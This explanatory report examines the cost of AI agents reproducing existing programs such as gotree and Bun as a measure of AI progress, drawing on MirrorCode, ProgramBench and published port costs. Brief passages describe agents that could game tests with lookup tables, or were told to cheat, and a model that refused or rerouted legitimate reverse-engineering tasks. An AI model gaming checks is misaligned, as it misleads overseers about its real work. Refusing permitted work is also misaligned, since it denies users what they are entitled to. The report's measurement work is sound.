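# The cost of reproducing existing software as a measure of AI progress

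## What does it mean to reproduce a software system, and why measure its cost?

In 2026 an AI agent rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, without seeing the original source. The run, part of Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, took 14 hours and cost $251. Cost figures now exist for small utilities and for programs of several hundred thousand lines. The question is whether the money and time AI needs to reproduce existing software measure AI progress well enough to use in forecasts.

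Reproducing a software system means writing new code that behaves the same way, though it may use a different programming language, algorithms or file layout. The reproduction cost is the expected spending to produce one copy that passes a stated test, including spending on failed attempts and human work.

### Agents, tokens and tests

A language model takes in text and puts out text, but building software also requires running commands. An agent is a model in a loop with tools that let it do this. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a final message, which ends the cycle. After a tool call, the software executes it,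 adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an agent fixing a bug reads several files, runs the tests to see what fails, edits the code, and runs the tests again until they pass. An agent rebuilding a whole program repeats the same cycle many more times.

The software around a model, called the harness, supplies its tools, runs its commands, manages its memory and, on large jobs, coordinates several agents. The dollar cost of reproducing a program therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can lower it without any change to the model. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 program-rebuilding tasks, uses a deliberately minimal harness so that its design would not affect the comparison between models.

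AI companies charge for this work by the token, which is a chunk of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have different prices. Output includes the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, so a short reply can be expensive.

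An agent's reading can easily cost more than its writing, because the harness resends the whole history at every step. Suppose a run has 200 steps, and each adds 500 tokens to the history, half written by the model and half returned by tools. The model writes 50,000 tokens in total but reads about 10 million. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the run costs about $82, nearly all of it for rereading. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million for tokens reread from a cache, so the cost drops to about $5 if every repeated token comes from the cache.

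Caching works only when the start of the new prompt matches the old one exactly. Bolin recalls a bug that made Codex list some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. A mistake like that can multiply the cost of a run without making the model worse at programming. Long runs also hit the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. The harness then has to replace the history with a shorter version.

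A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper job because, as OpenAI notes, models differ in how many tokens they use on the same task. A measure that uses prices should therefore track the cost of the finished work. Users can also pay more to save some time. Anthropic offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price per token, so two people could reproduce the same program with the same model and report quite different costs and completion times.

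It remains to decide when a reproduction is finished. A software test runs a program on some input and checks the result against the correct one, and a test suite is a collection of such tests. Reproduction has an advantage over most programming because the original program (the reference program) can supply the correct results when run on the same input. The acceptance bar is the stated standard a copy must meet to count as finished. MirrorCode requires the copy to produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Even the gotree run fell short of this, failing one of 2,001 tests.

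If the agent could see all the tests, it could pass them by writing a lookup table that pairs each test input with its expected output, without reproducing the program. Epoch AI therefore holds back about a third of the tests, on average, and uses these held-out tests only for scoring. This prevents the agent from passing with a lookup table, but the suite is still incomplete, because programs accept endlessly many inputs and a suite tries only some of them. Line coverage, the share of the original's code that runs at least once during testing, is a rough measure of how complete a suite is. The suite that Yang and colleagues generated for the interpreter of the PHP language reaches 62%, and the PHP developers' own suite reaches only 65%. A copy of PHP could therefore pass every test and still get wrong, or leave out, the features implemented by code that the tests never run.

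### What the agent has to work from

Producing a working copy of a program can be a very different job depending on what the agent has at the start, mainly whether it has the original source code. An agent without the source is reimplementing the program, while an agent with the source is porting it, usually to another language.

Yang and colleagues set the barest version of the reimplementation task. Their agents get a compiled program, which they can run but not read, and its user documentation. They have no internet access and never see the tests. An agent can discover everything the hidden tests check by running the original program, but it has to think of the right things to try. Yang and colleagues liken this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen when a user runs a command with a certain option. Much of the cost of a run can come from such questions. The agent must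 also judge when it has asked enough, and stopping too early produces a bad copy even though the run costs little.

The job is different again when the agent has no program to run, only a written specification such as a technical standard or a research paper that describes an algorithm. If the document is precise, the agent may need little exploration. If it leaves a case open, the agent can't find out how the original handled that case, however much money is spent, because it can't run the original. The cost of an exact copy then depends at least as much on the quality of the document as on the ability of the agent.

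MirrorCode makes the task easier by giving the agent visible tests. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it also receives example tests and a tool that scores its current code against them. These help it see what remains to be done and how much already works. It still has no source code or internet access, and Epoch AI stresses that it therefore has to devise a structure for the entire program, whereas a translator could go through the old code piece by piece.

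A port starts with that structure, because the old code already shows how its developers divided up the problem, which data structures they chose and how they handled odd cases. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing application acts as a specification, but adds that its "hidden behavior is exactly what agents miss". Ports have also been much larger. Engineers ported about 535,000 lines of Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days with dozens of agents in parallel. GitHub's port of the software behind its Copilot agent came to over 800,000 lines and took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of one engineer's time.

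GitHub's port cost more per line than gotree's reproduction, even though a port gives the agent more to work from. The port cost 15 cents per line of new code, not counting the engineer's pay, while gotree cost about 1.6 cents per line of the original. GitHub's copy had to work inside a product the company was still shipping, and gotree's had to match outputs in a sandbox. A cost per line means little unless it is reported with the starting materials and the standard the copy had to meet.

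### Holding the target fixed

Most AI benchmarks fix a set of tasks and report what share of them a model solves. Many software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), whereas a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. To measure reproduction cost, researchers instead fix the program to be reproduced and the standard the copy must meet, then record the cost of meeting it, so progress appears as a fall in that cost.

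AI researchers have tried this before, with a different kind of target. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* was an open competition in training models, judged on how long training took and what it cost in rented computing. Its best-known target was an image classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier's five best guesses had to include the right label for at least 93% of the validation images. Between September 2018 and March 2020, the best time fell from about 18 minutes to 2 minutes 38 seconds, and the best cost fell from $12.60 to $7.43. Training thus became almost seven times faster, while its cost fell by less than half. A team at Alibaba Cloud held both final records, but its fastest entry used 16 machines and cost $14.42, while its cheapest was a separate entry that used a single machine.

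Several of the organisers' concerns also apply to software. In Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018), they asked whether competitors could simply submit their luckiest run. They repeated the leading single-server entries and found that these almost always reached the target, with fairly little variation in time. They could check this because all the entrants in the image tasks had published their code, though the rules did not require it. They also found that the choice of threshold was critical, because some methods reach a lower accuracy very quickly but can't reach a higher one, so a lax target rewards the wrong methods. Similarly, an agent reproducing software could quickly pass 95% of the tests with a design that can never pass the rest.

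DAWNBench also shows how a fixed task becomes less useful for measuring progress as its cost falls. By 2019, the two cheapest entries for classifying 10,000 ImageNet pictures cost $0.00, rounded to the cent. Costs can't fall below zero, so a task that is already almost free can show little further progress.

Software has its own, older tradition of pricing a rebuild, although its authors estimated the cost and never paid it. Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, asked what it would take to develop Red Hat Linux 7.1, an operating system with its bundled applications, from scratch by conventional means. He counted 30,152,114 lines of code and applied COCOMO, a cost model that Barry Boehm published in 1981:

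person-months of work = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

Because the exponent is slightly above 1, a large program takes more work per line than a small one. Wheeler applied the formula to each component separately and added up the results, which gave about 8,000 person-years. At an average salary of $56,286 and a multiplier of 2.4 for overhead, the total was $1.07 billion in 2000 dollars. The model covers design, coding, testing and documentation but leaves out planning and working out requirements.

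The dollar estimate is less precise than the line count. It would have been about a quarter higher if Wheeler had treated the whole distribution as one program instead of many. In *The Linux Kernel*, Wheeler (2004) revisited another person's estimate of $176 million for redeveloping the core of Linux and, using a more detailed model, arrived at $612 million for the same software.

Such figures have another problem as the human side of a comparison with AI. Wheeler's formula gives about 44 person-months for gotree's 16,000 lines, while Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to reimplement it. The formula may just fit a program like this poorly, but the two estimates also describe different jobs. Wheeler was estimating original development, whereas Epoch's engineer has a finished program to copy and tests to check against. Much of the work of developing software is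 finding out what to build, and someone reproducing a program doesn't have to repeat that work.

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, updated the method with a later version of the same cost model, according to The Stack. It estimated that rewriting all widely used open-source packages once, excluding operating systems, would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses the packages had to write its own, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much, according to The Decoder. This gap is a reason not to treat the cost of rebuilding software as a measure of its value to users. An agent that reproduces a package for a few hundred dollars has lowered the cost of writing it once, but the package may be worth just as much to its users as before.

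AI agents make it possible to measure the cost of a rebuild directly. Wheeler had to estimate it because nobody was going to spend a billion dollars to find out. Now someone can have an agent do the rebuild, record the cost, and repeat the experiment with next year's model. The human cost is still mostly an estimate, and Epoch's range for gotree is wide enough to change any claimed saving by a factor of eight.

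The cost of reproducing software is measured in dollars and days, which are easier to understand than most benchmark scores. The price can also keep falling for some time after models reach 100 percent, when a percentage score no longer shows progress. Yang and colleagues include the SQLite database and the FFmpeg video tools, which people rely on and which were not written to test AI.

One reason to doubt the measure is that most of the targets are open-source programs, whose code the models may well have seen in training. The targets also vary in difficulty, and size is only a loose guide to it. Those in ProgramBench range from 212 lines to 2.7 million. A reader commenting under Epoch AI's newsletter objected that most MirrorCode programs are collections of small standard functions with little architecture to work out, which suits a language model well. Outside the benchmarks, the reported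 costs may come mostly from successful projects, because a company that spends $120,000 on a port and then throws it away has little reason to publicize it.

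## How is the cost of one reproduction worked out?

A reproduction cost is specific to a program, an acceptance bar and a date. The date determines which models and harnesses were available and what their tokens cost. With all three fixed, the reproduction cost is the expected spending using the cheapest available method. Most published figures cover only one run. If that run succeeded, the figure leaves out the failed runs that the next person should expect to pay for.

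### Paying for failed attempts

Suppose an attempt costs *c*, checking the result costs *v*, and the result passes with probability *p*. If every attempt has the same chance and the outcomes are independent, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get a success. Someone has to check each of them, so

expected cost = (*c* + *v*) / *p*

If an attempt costs $251, as the gotree run did, checking costs $10, and the chance of passing is one in three, the expected cost of a successful reproduction is $261 divided by 1/3, or $783. One-off spending, such as building the tests, is added after this division. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same idea to questions with right answers. It ranks language models by the expected cost of a correct solution and compares the cheapest with a human expert.

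A model that succeeds less often can still cost less per success. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), one system succeeds in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, but the second costs a tenth as much per attempt, so its average cost per success is about half as high. Budgeting only for the average number of attempts is risky. At a 10% success rate, the average is 10 attempts, but it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

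For large programs, *p* is hard to measure because each attempt is expensive. Epoch AI runs each task on its MirrorCode leaderboard three times. Even if *p* were only 0.37, all three runs would succeed about 5% of the time, so after three successes the expected cost could plausibly be anything from *c* to 2.7*c*. Three failures give no estimate. No copy of gotree has succeeded by MirrorCode's standard, since even Epoch AI's best copies failed a test, so $251 is only the price of a nearly perfect copy.

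How strictly success is defined can also change which model is cheapest. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares eighteen models on 507 business tasks, with 20 tries at each task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful try, at 12.7 cents, and GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth. When a task counted only if the model succeeded all 20 times, GPT-5.4 was cheapest at $6.80 per task, Astra was second and Sol was third.

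The formula underestimates the cost when attempts fail for the same reason. If a manual misleads a model about some feature, it will probably do so again next time, so a failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts on half the programs and 10% of attempts on the other half. The average *p* is 0.5, so the formula gives a cost of 2*c* if checking is free. The correct figure is the average of *c*/0.9 and *c*/0.1, or about 5.6*c*. If there is any chance that the agent can never succeed, the expected cost of retrying without limit is infinite. In practice, attempts have to be capped, and the cost then means little without the share of programs still unfinished at the cap.

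Huang (2026) measured this effect in *The Retry Tax*, using recorded runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on 500 bug-fixing tasks. The agent completed 59.7% of tasks on the first attempt. If every task had the same 59.7% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would have completed 97% of them. Instead, four attempts completed 70.0%, and the cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32. The few tasks that only the fourth attempt completed cost about $10 each. Bug fixes are much smaller jobs than whole programs, but for tasks of any size, the easy ones are completed first and the harder ones are left for later attempts.

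Attempts also differ in cost, so it matters when someone gives up on one. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives a hypothetical example. A prover solves a problem for $1 with probability 0.8 and for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. The average cost per success, including failures, is about $23. Running two provers at once and stopping both as soon as either succeeds cuts this to about $10, because a quick success by one usually stops the other before its search becomes expensive.

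These calculations assume a check that can tell a good copy from a bad one. Suppose 10% of copies are good, and the check passes all of them but also 5% of the bad ones. It accepts 14.5% of copies, and nearly a third of those are bad. The cost per accepted copy is 6.9*c*, while the cost per good copy is still 10*c*, so accepting bad copies makes reproduction look cheaper. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigns a penalty to each wrong acceptance and calculates the number of attempts after which trying again does more harm than good.

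Retrying can also make a good set of held-out tests less reliable. Anyone who retries until a copy passes the tests has used them to choose that copy, and needs a new set, made with the reference program, to measure how good it is.

### What belongs in the bill

A full bill covers:

- tokens, with a separate price for each type
- the machines that run the agents' commands and tests
- building the harness and the tests
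- the pay of the people who plan and supervise the work
- failed runs and false starts
- checking the result
- repairing faults that turn up after acceptance

Published figures usually cover only part of the cost. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the cost of porting Bun, the JavaScript system he created, at around $165,000. This is the list price of the tokens used up to the day he merged the new code, including those used in false starts and by the agents that reviewed each change. It leaves out the rented server and Sumner's pay, although he spent about three hours planning the port with the model and then watched over the agents for most of 11 days.

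Sumner also already had two expensive tools. The first was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could coordinate the agents. He writes that he would otherwise have had to build his own harness. The second was Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks and could test the new version unchanged because the suite is written in TypeScript. Someone porting a program without such a suite would have to pay for one. MirrorCode's cost per run also leaves out the cost of the tests, though Epoch AI had to assemble hundreds or thousands of them for each program.

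The bill covers only the work done up to the merge, but the team kept working afterward. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and his team has since fixed them all. The team also went through 11 rounds of security review. Some of this work improved Bun beyond the original, so the cost of reproduction should include the repairs but not those improvements.

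The missing items matter more for some programs than for others. At $150 an hour and eight hours a day, 11 days of supervision would add $13,200 to Bun's bill, or 8%. Hosting 64 agents nonstop for those 11 days would add about $1,350, at the rate of $0.08 an hour per running agent given in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

Hardware can also account for most of the cost. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and gave them continuous use of four servers with Nvidia H100 chips. Experiments on those servers made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness was inefficient, but a program that needs such hardware for its tests would be expensive to reproduce even if the tokens were free.

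### Checking the Bun figure

Sumner gives the number of tokens of each type, so anyone can check his total. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the price for rereading cached text as $1 per million tokens.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
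|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 |
| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 |
| Total | | | $165,500 |

The total matches. Rereading cached text is the largest item, at over 43%, and everything the agents wrote accounts for about 21%. There were about 12 cached tokens for every uncached one. Without a cache, the same tokens would have cost $813,500. At the current prices of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, they would cost $89,200.

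The table may slightly understate the cost, because storing text in the cache costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to keep text for five minutes and twice the normal price to keep it for an hour. Sumner's total is consistent with a calculation without this surcharge. If all the uncached input had gone into the five-minute cache, the bill would have been $180,250.

The cost of a reproduction would be hard to predict from the size of the program. *Sloc Cloc and Code* (Boyter, 2026) describes LOCOMO, a cost model for code written by language models, which Boyter has added to his line-counting tool. Such a model has to account for much more than the finished code. For the new version of Bun, agents produced almost 900 output tokens for each of about 780,000 lines of Rust. A line of code is rarely more than a few dozen tokens long, so most of the output must have been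 reasoning, reviews, commands and code that didn't make it into the final version.

Also, nobody paid the $165,000. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Willison, 2026), a short note on Sumner's post, mentions that Anthropic employees don't have to pay for their tokens. The company did have to pay for chips and electricity, but the amount can't be worked out from the list price, which includes an unknown margin. Some outside customers also pay less than the list price, because Anthropic negotiates discounts with large customers and charges half price for work that can wait to be processed in a batch.

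The AI provider's list price shows what a reproduction would cost an outsider, and anyone can look it up. The provider's own cost would be a better measure of the resources the job uses. A company can lower its list price by cutting its margin, without any technical progress, so a fall in reproduction cost at list prices may partly reflect competition between AI companies.

### The cost of the human alternative

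The human cost is what the same reproduction would cost without AI. For both gotree and Bun, it is an estimate, and the choice of estimate can change the answer more than any part of the AI cost.

COCOMO, the formula Wheeler used to price Linux, gives 44 person-months for gotree, far more than Epoch AI's figure of 2 to 17 weeks. For Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, COCOMO gives about 1,760 person-months, or 147 person-years, but Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well could have ported it in about a year.

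The formula is a poor fit for Bun in any case, since Boehm derived it from projects of 2,000 to 100,000 lines. An online calculator from the University of Houston–Clear Lake quotes Boehm's view that it is good for "rough order of magnitude estimates", and labels the model obsolete. The constants that Wheeler used, 2.4 and 1.05, are also meant for small, stable projects. According to the University of Waterloo's *Constructive Cost Model*, a set of teaching slides, projects of more than 300,000 lines should use 3.6 and 1.20. Those constants raise the estimate for Bun to about 564 person-years, even further from Sumner's.

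A better explanation, as with gotree, is that COCOMO estimates the cost of developing software from scratch. Sumner's three engineers would have had much less work to do, because they could have translated one file at a time, kept the existing architecture and used the old tests to find their mistakes.

An hourly wage then converts the person-months to dollars. METR uses $150 an hour for skilled contributors and warns that the true cost of their time could be much higher or lower. The table uses that rate, with 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years. The AI cost is $251 for gotree and about $178,000 for Bun, including Sumner's supervision.

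| Program | Human baseline | Human cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | 2 weeks (Epoch AI, low) | $12,000 | 2.1% |
| gotree | 17 weeks (Epoch AI, high) | $102,000 | 0.25% |
| gotree | 44 person-months (COCOMO) | $1.1 million | 0.02% |
| Bun | 3 person-years (Sumner) | $900,000 | 20% |
| Bun | 147 person-years (COCOMO) | $44 million | 0.4% |

The agents ported Bun for a fifth of the human cost or for less than a two-hundredth, depending on the baseline. The result also depends on the assumed wage, which can be hard to see in old tools. Willison (2025), in *SLOCCount in WebAssembly*, put Wheeler's line counter on the web and used it to estimate the cost of a 13,490-line program at $415,101. The formula gives exactly this figure with the salary and overhead Wheeler assumed for the year 2000, so the estimate was based on wages 25 years out of date.

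A measure of reproduction should compare the agent with a person who starts with the same materials and has to meet the same standard. Epoch AI's and Sumner's estimates do this, but both are uncertain. Epoch's range is wide, and Sumner's figure is one engineer's judgement about a project he ran with a model his employer sells.

The baseline matters very little for measuring how fast agents are getting cheaper. If the AI cost of porting Bun halves in a year, its share of the human cost also halves, whether the human cost is $900,000 or $44 million. But predictions of when agents will become cheaper than people depend heavily on the baseline.

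Even with a good baseline, the difference between the two costs isn't money saved. Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year on the port, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. In a study of the engineers behind OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the engineers' changes would have taken without AI. It treats the results as only an upper bound on the time saved, because the engineers would otherwise have built less or built differently.

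### Calendar time

Wall-clock time, from the start of the work to an accepted copy, needs its own calculation because several agents can work at once. Some of the work has to happen in order. Agents can't fix the errors in a module before someone has written it, for example. If the job takes *W* agent-hours in total and a share *s* of it is sequential, then with *n* agents

wall-clock time = *sW* + (1 − *s*)*W* / *n*

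A job of 2,000 agent-hours would take one agent 83 days. If 5% of the work is sequential, 16 agents would need 100 + 1,900/16, or about 219 hours, and 64 agents would need about 130 hours. Quadrupling the number of agents cuts the time by only about 40%, and no number of agents can get it below the 100 hours of sequential work.

The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the agents don't get in each other's way. Early in the Bun port, agents ran commands that disturbed one another's unfinished changes, and later a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. Extra agents also tend to add to the token bill, since each has to read the instructions and the relevant code for itself. Running several complete attempts side by side instead brings the first success forward, but it can't help when one attempt takes longer than the time available. One of MirrorCode's runs took 19 days,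 for example, and running more copies of an attempt that long would not meet a one-week deadline.

People run into the same limit. COCOMO's second formula estimates a project's length in months as 2.5 × (person-months)^0.38, with constants listed in Rochester Institute of Technology course notes. For Bun, it gives about 43 months, with an average of 41 people working. Compared with Sumner's shorter baseline of a year, the agents' 11 days were about 33 times as fast, but the cost was only about five times lower. Dozens of agents working day and night save far more time than money, so neither figure can be used as a substitute for the other.

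The standard for accepting a reproduction affects the measured time as well as the cost. Sumner counts 11 days from the start on May 3 to the merge on May 14, when the new version passed all of Bun's tests. The first version of Claude Code to use the port came out on June 17, 45 days after the start. On July 8, when Sumner published his account, Bun's users could still get the port only as a preview.

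## What have controlled reimplementation tests found?

The best AI models of late 2026 can rebuild about one in five of the programs in ProgramBench without seeing their source code or tests. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed every hidden test on 38 of the 200 programs, Claude Opus 5.5 on 37 and GPT-6 Astra on 11. When Yang and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models they tried passed every test on any program.

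| Model | Programs with all tests passed | Programs with at least 95% passed | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 | 127 | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% |

The three models pass nearly the same share of tests on average, but Astra completes fewer than a third as many programs as Fable 5.2. The acceptance threshold matters even more than the choice of model. If passing 95% of tests were enough, Fable 5.2 would have 127 reproductions instead of 38 for the same total cost, and the apparent cost of each would fall by 70%.

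It is not certain which model earned the Fable score. When outside testers ran the earlier Claude Fable 5, it refused some prompts or routed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% for ProgramBench. The benchmark's instructions describe the task as reverse engineering, which may trigger a cybersecurity filter. Some continued rerouting could explain why Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 now score almost the same, but two strong models could also tie without it. A cost record should therefore name the model that did the work, which may differ from the one the tester requested.

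### Inside a MirrorCode task

MirrorCode, the source of the gotree run, came out before these models. Epoch AI and METR published its preliminary results in April 2026 and the full benchmark in June. The benchmark's 25 targets are command-line programs, which users run by typing a command and which output text. They include Unix utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics.

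Epoch AI chooses which of six programming languages the agent must use. The agent then works in a sealed environment, where it can run the original program, read its documentation and check its own code against the visible tests any number of times.

Once the agent submits its code, Epoch AI copies it into a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a reimplementation that calls the original will fail. The scoring program runs the visible tests and the held-out tests, and the held-out tests make up 34% of the total on average. It compares the normal output and error messages with the original's, and a test fails if even one character differs. No agent that Epoch AI told to get a high score by cheating succeeded with the current harness. Successful cheating would make the cost of reproducing software look much lower than it is.

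According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 56%, while every model failed on the most complex tasks. Opus 4.7's $251 copy of gotree failed only one test, which covers an unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. Gotree has more than 40 commands, so the copy would be as good as the original for most users.

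MirrorCode's 19-day, $2,600 run took about 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only about ten times as much.

Epoch AI has since changed the rules for its public leaderboard. It dropped the small programs and kept the 15 medium and large ones. Agents now have to write each program in two languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada. An attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so the 19-day run would now hit the time limit. For the original results, Epoch AI used all 25 programs, set no time limit and allowed 1 billion tokens on all but the largest targets. Opus 4.7's 56% therefore can't be the starting point for a trend on the new leaderboard.

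### Inside a ProgramBench task

ProgramBench has eight times as many programs, because Yang and colleagues had agents do most of the building. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled each program from its public source. It then wrote tests with access to the source, measured which lines of code they ran, and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. The researchers discarded tests that the original program didn't pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

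The researchers capped spending on writing the tests at $3 for each of three steps, or $9 per program. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests covered 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the programs' own tests. The cost of writing tests, which most published cost figures exclude, may therefore be small for command-line programs. It would be larger for software whose output is harder to compare automatically.

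An agent attempting one of these programs gets six hours and 1,000 steps, and may write in any language. In May, Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs at an average cost of $3.81 per attempt.

No model completed a program, so the May results don't show what a full reproduction costs. Dividing the total cost of all 200 attempts by the number that reached 95% gives a cost per near-copy.

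| Model | Cost per attempt | Attempts reaching 95% | Spending per near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.81 | 3.0% | $127 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $11.38 | 2.5% | $455 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $27.09 | 1.6% | about $1,700 |

The other six models never reached 95%, so they have no comparable cost figure, although some cost only a few cents per attempt. The $127 figure applies only to the few easiest programs in the set.

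Models tended to score low on the same programs. They did best on small utilities such as gron, which makes data files easier to search, and worst on systems such as FFmpeg and PHP. Size only partly explains the difference. By August 2026, the best public score was 71.6% for SQLite, which has about 75,000 lines of code, and 19.0% for ctags, a tool that indexes source code and has about 63,000 lines. ctags may be harder because it has to handle many programming languages, each with its own rules to discover.

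### One model, two very different scores

Opus 4.7 took both tests within a few months, with a simple harness each time, and scored 56% on MirrorCode and zero on ProgramBench.

Program size can't explain the difference. The median ProgramBench target has 8,635 lines, so more than half are smaller than gotree, which Opus 4.7 copied almost perfectly. ProgramBench also let its agents choose which programming language to use, which should have made the task easier.

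Both benchmarks also require a perfect score, so that rule alone can't explain the gap. Opus 4.7 rarely got close enough on ProgramBench for the last few tests to matter. Newer models get close more often. Fable 5.2 fails to complete 162 programs, but it passes at least 95% of the tests on 89 of them, so the perfect-score rule now accounts for more than half of its failures.

A bigger difference is how much the agents spent. The gotree run cost 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench attempt. Yang and colleagues found that agents chose to stop in 98.1% of their 1,800 runs, rather than being cut off by the six-hour limit. Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls to the model out of an allowed 1,000. GPT 5.4 issued a median of only 17 commands, and in 39.5% of its runs it never revised a file it had written.

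Spending more doesn't guarantee a better copy. Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per attempt as Opus 4.7 and produced about half as many near-copies. But an agent that stops after reproducing a third of a program cannot pass, whatever its budget.

*What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) tested whether agents do better with help in judging when they have finished. The report comes from Factory, which makes the coding agent Droid. It covers three models and 24 of the hardest ProgramBench programs. Each model attempted each program once as a single agent and once as a team of agents.

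The team consisted of three agents running the same model. A validator first explored the original program and built its own test cases. An implementer then wrote the copy without seeing those cases. After each round of testing, an orchestrator told the implementer which features were missing or wrong, and decided when to stop.

For gdal, a large toolkit for maps and satellite images, a single agent running Fable 5 wrote 17,000 lines in 15 hours before declaring the work finished. Its copy passed 36% of the hidden tests. The team wrote 115,000 lines over 197 hours and reached 90%, using 14 times as many credits. The validator, which identified what was missing, accounted for only about 2% of the team's spending, and most of the extra money went on building the missing parts.

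Across the programs, the median score rose from 56.7% to 89.3% for Fable 5, from 45.1% to 75.4% for Kimi K3 and from 48.6% to 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (In six of the Fable comparisons, Factory used Opus because safeguards had blocked Fable.) There were exceptions, such as lnav, a log file viewer, where Sol's score fell from 43.5% to 20.6% when it worked as a team.

These results are good evidence that single agents stop too early, but weaker evidence for Factory's solution, which the company plans to build into its product. Factory ran each combination only once, and the teams spent far more than the single agents. Luan argues that a larger budget wouldn't have helped the single agents, since they stopped on their own. But a harness can tell an agent to keep going. Factory could have measured how much of the gain came from the validator by adding a third set of runs, in which a single agent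 had to continue until it had spent as much as the team.

Visible tests probably explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. A MirrorCode agent can always see which of its example tests still fail, so it has a reason to continue. A ProgramBench agent has to build its own check, and in May most agents apparently didn't build a good enough one. The evidence is indirect. The cleanest experiment would have agents reimplement the same programs with and without visible tests, at the same budget.

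ProgramBench may also contain some unfair tasks. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. But Luan mentions a score that depended on an undocumented environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the system around it. An agent could explore the original program for days without thinking to try it. Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, produced 50 new ones for *ProgramBench Vetted* after an audit found problems with duplicate tests, faulty environments and fairness. A few unfair tasks would lower the highest achievable score, but they can't explain why Opus 4.7 scored below 95% on almost every program.

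The scoring rules can also change a result substantially. Luan reports an official score of 99.4% and a raw score of 74.0% for one team's copy of proj, a tool for converting map coordinates. The two scores are presumably based on different sets of tests. Scores from May and late 2026 are directly comparable only if the scoring stayed the same.

### Complete copies and partial credit

A perfect score is a strict requirement for a program with hundreds of tests. If a copy had the same independent chance of passing each of 770 tests, that chance would have to be about 99.91% for the copy to have a 50% chance of passing them all. In practice, failures cluster, because one missing feature can break dozens of tests at once. A copy that fails 5% of its tests might therefore need only one small repair, or it might need a new design.

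The same gap appears in tests of other kinds of software. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), agents build 17 web products modelled on widely used software, through a series of 241 feature requests. An agent with a web browser then uses each finished product as a user would, following 544 test plans in all. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds work completely. If failures were independent, a 2% failure rate with an average of 32 plans per product would leave about 52% of builds fully working, so these failures also cluster, but only somewhat.

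The strict bar gives a cost measure a clear meaning, but it can hide large improvements. In Factory's Fable 5 runs, replacing the single agent with a team raised the number of programs that passed more than 95% of tests from one to six out of 24. Factory spent many times more on the team, but the number of perfect copies stayed at zero. The closest, a copy of a text-filtering tool called peco, passed 1,210 of 1,215 tests.

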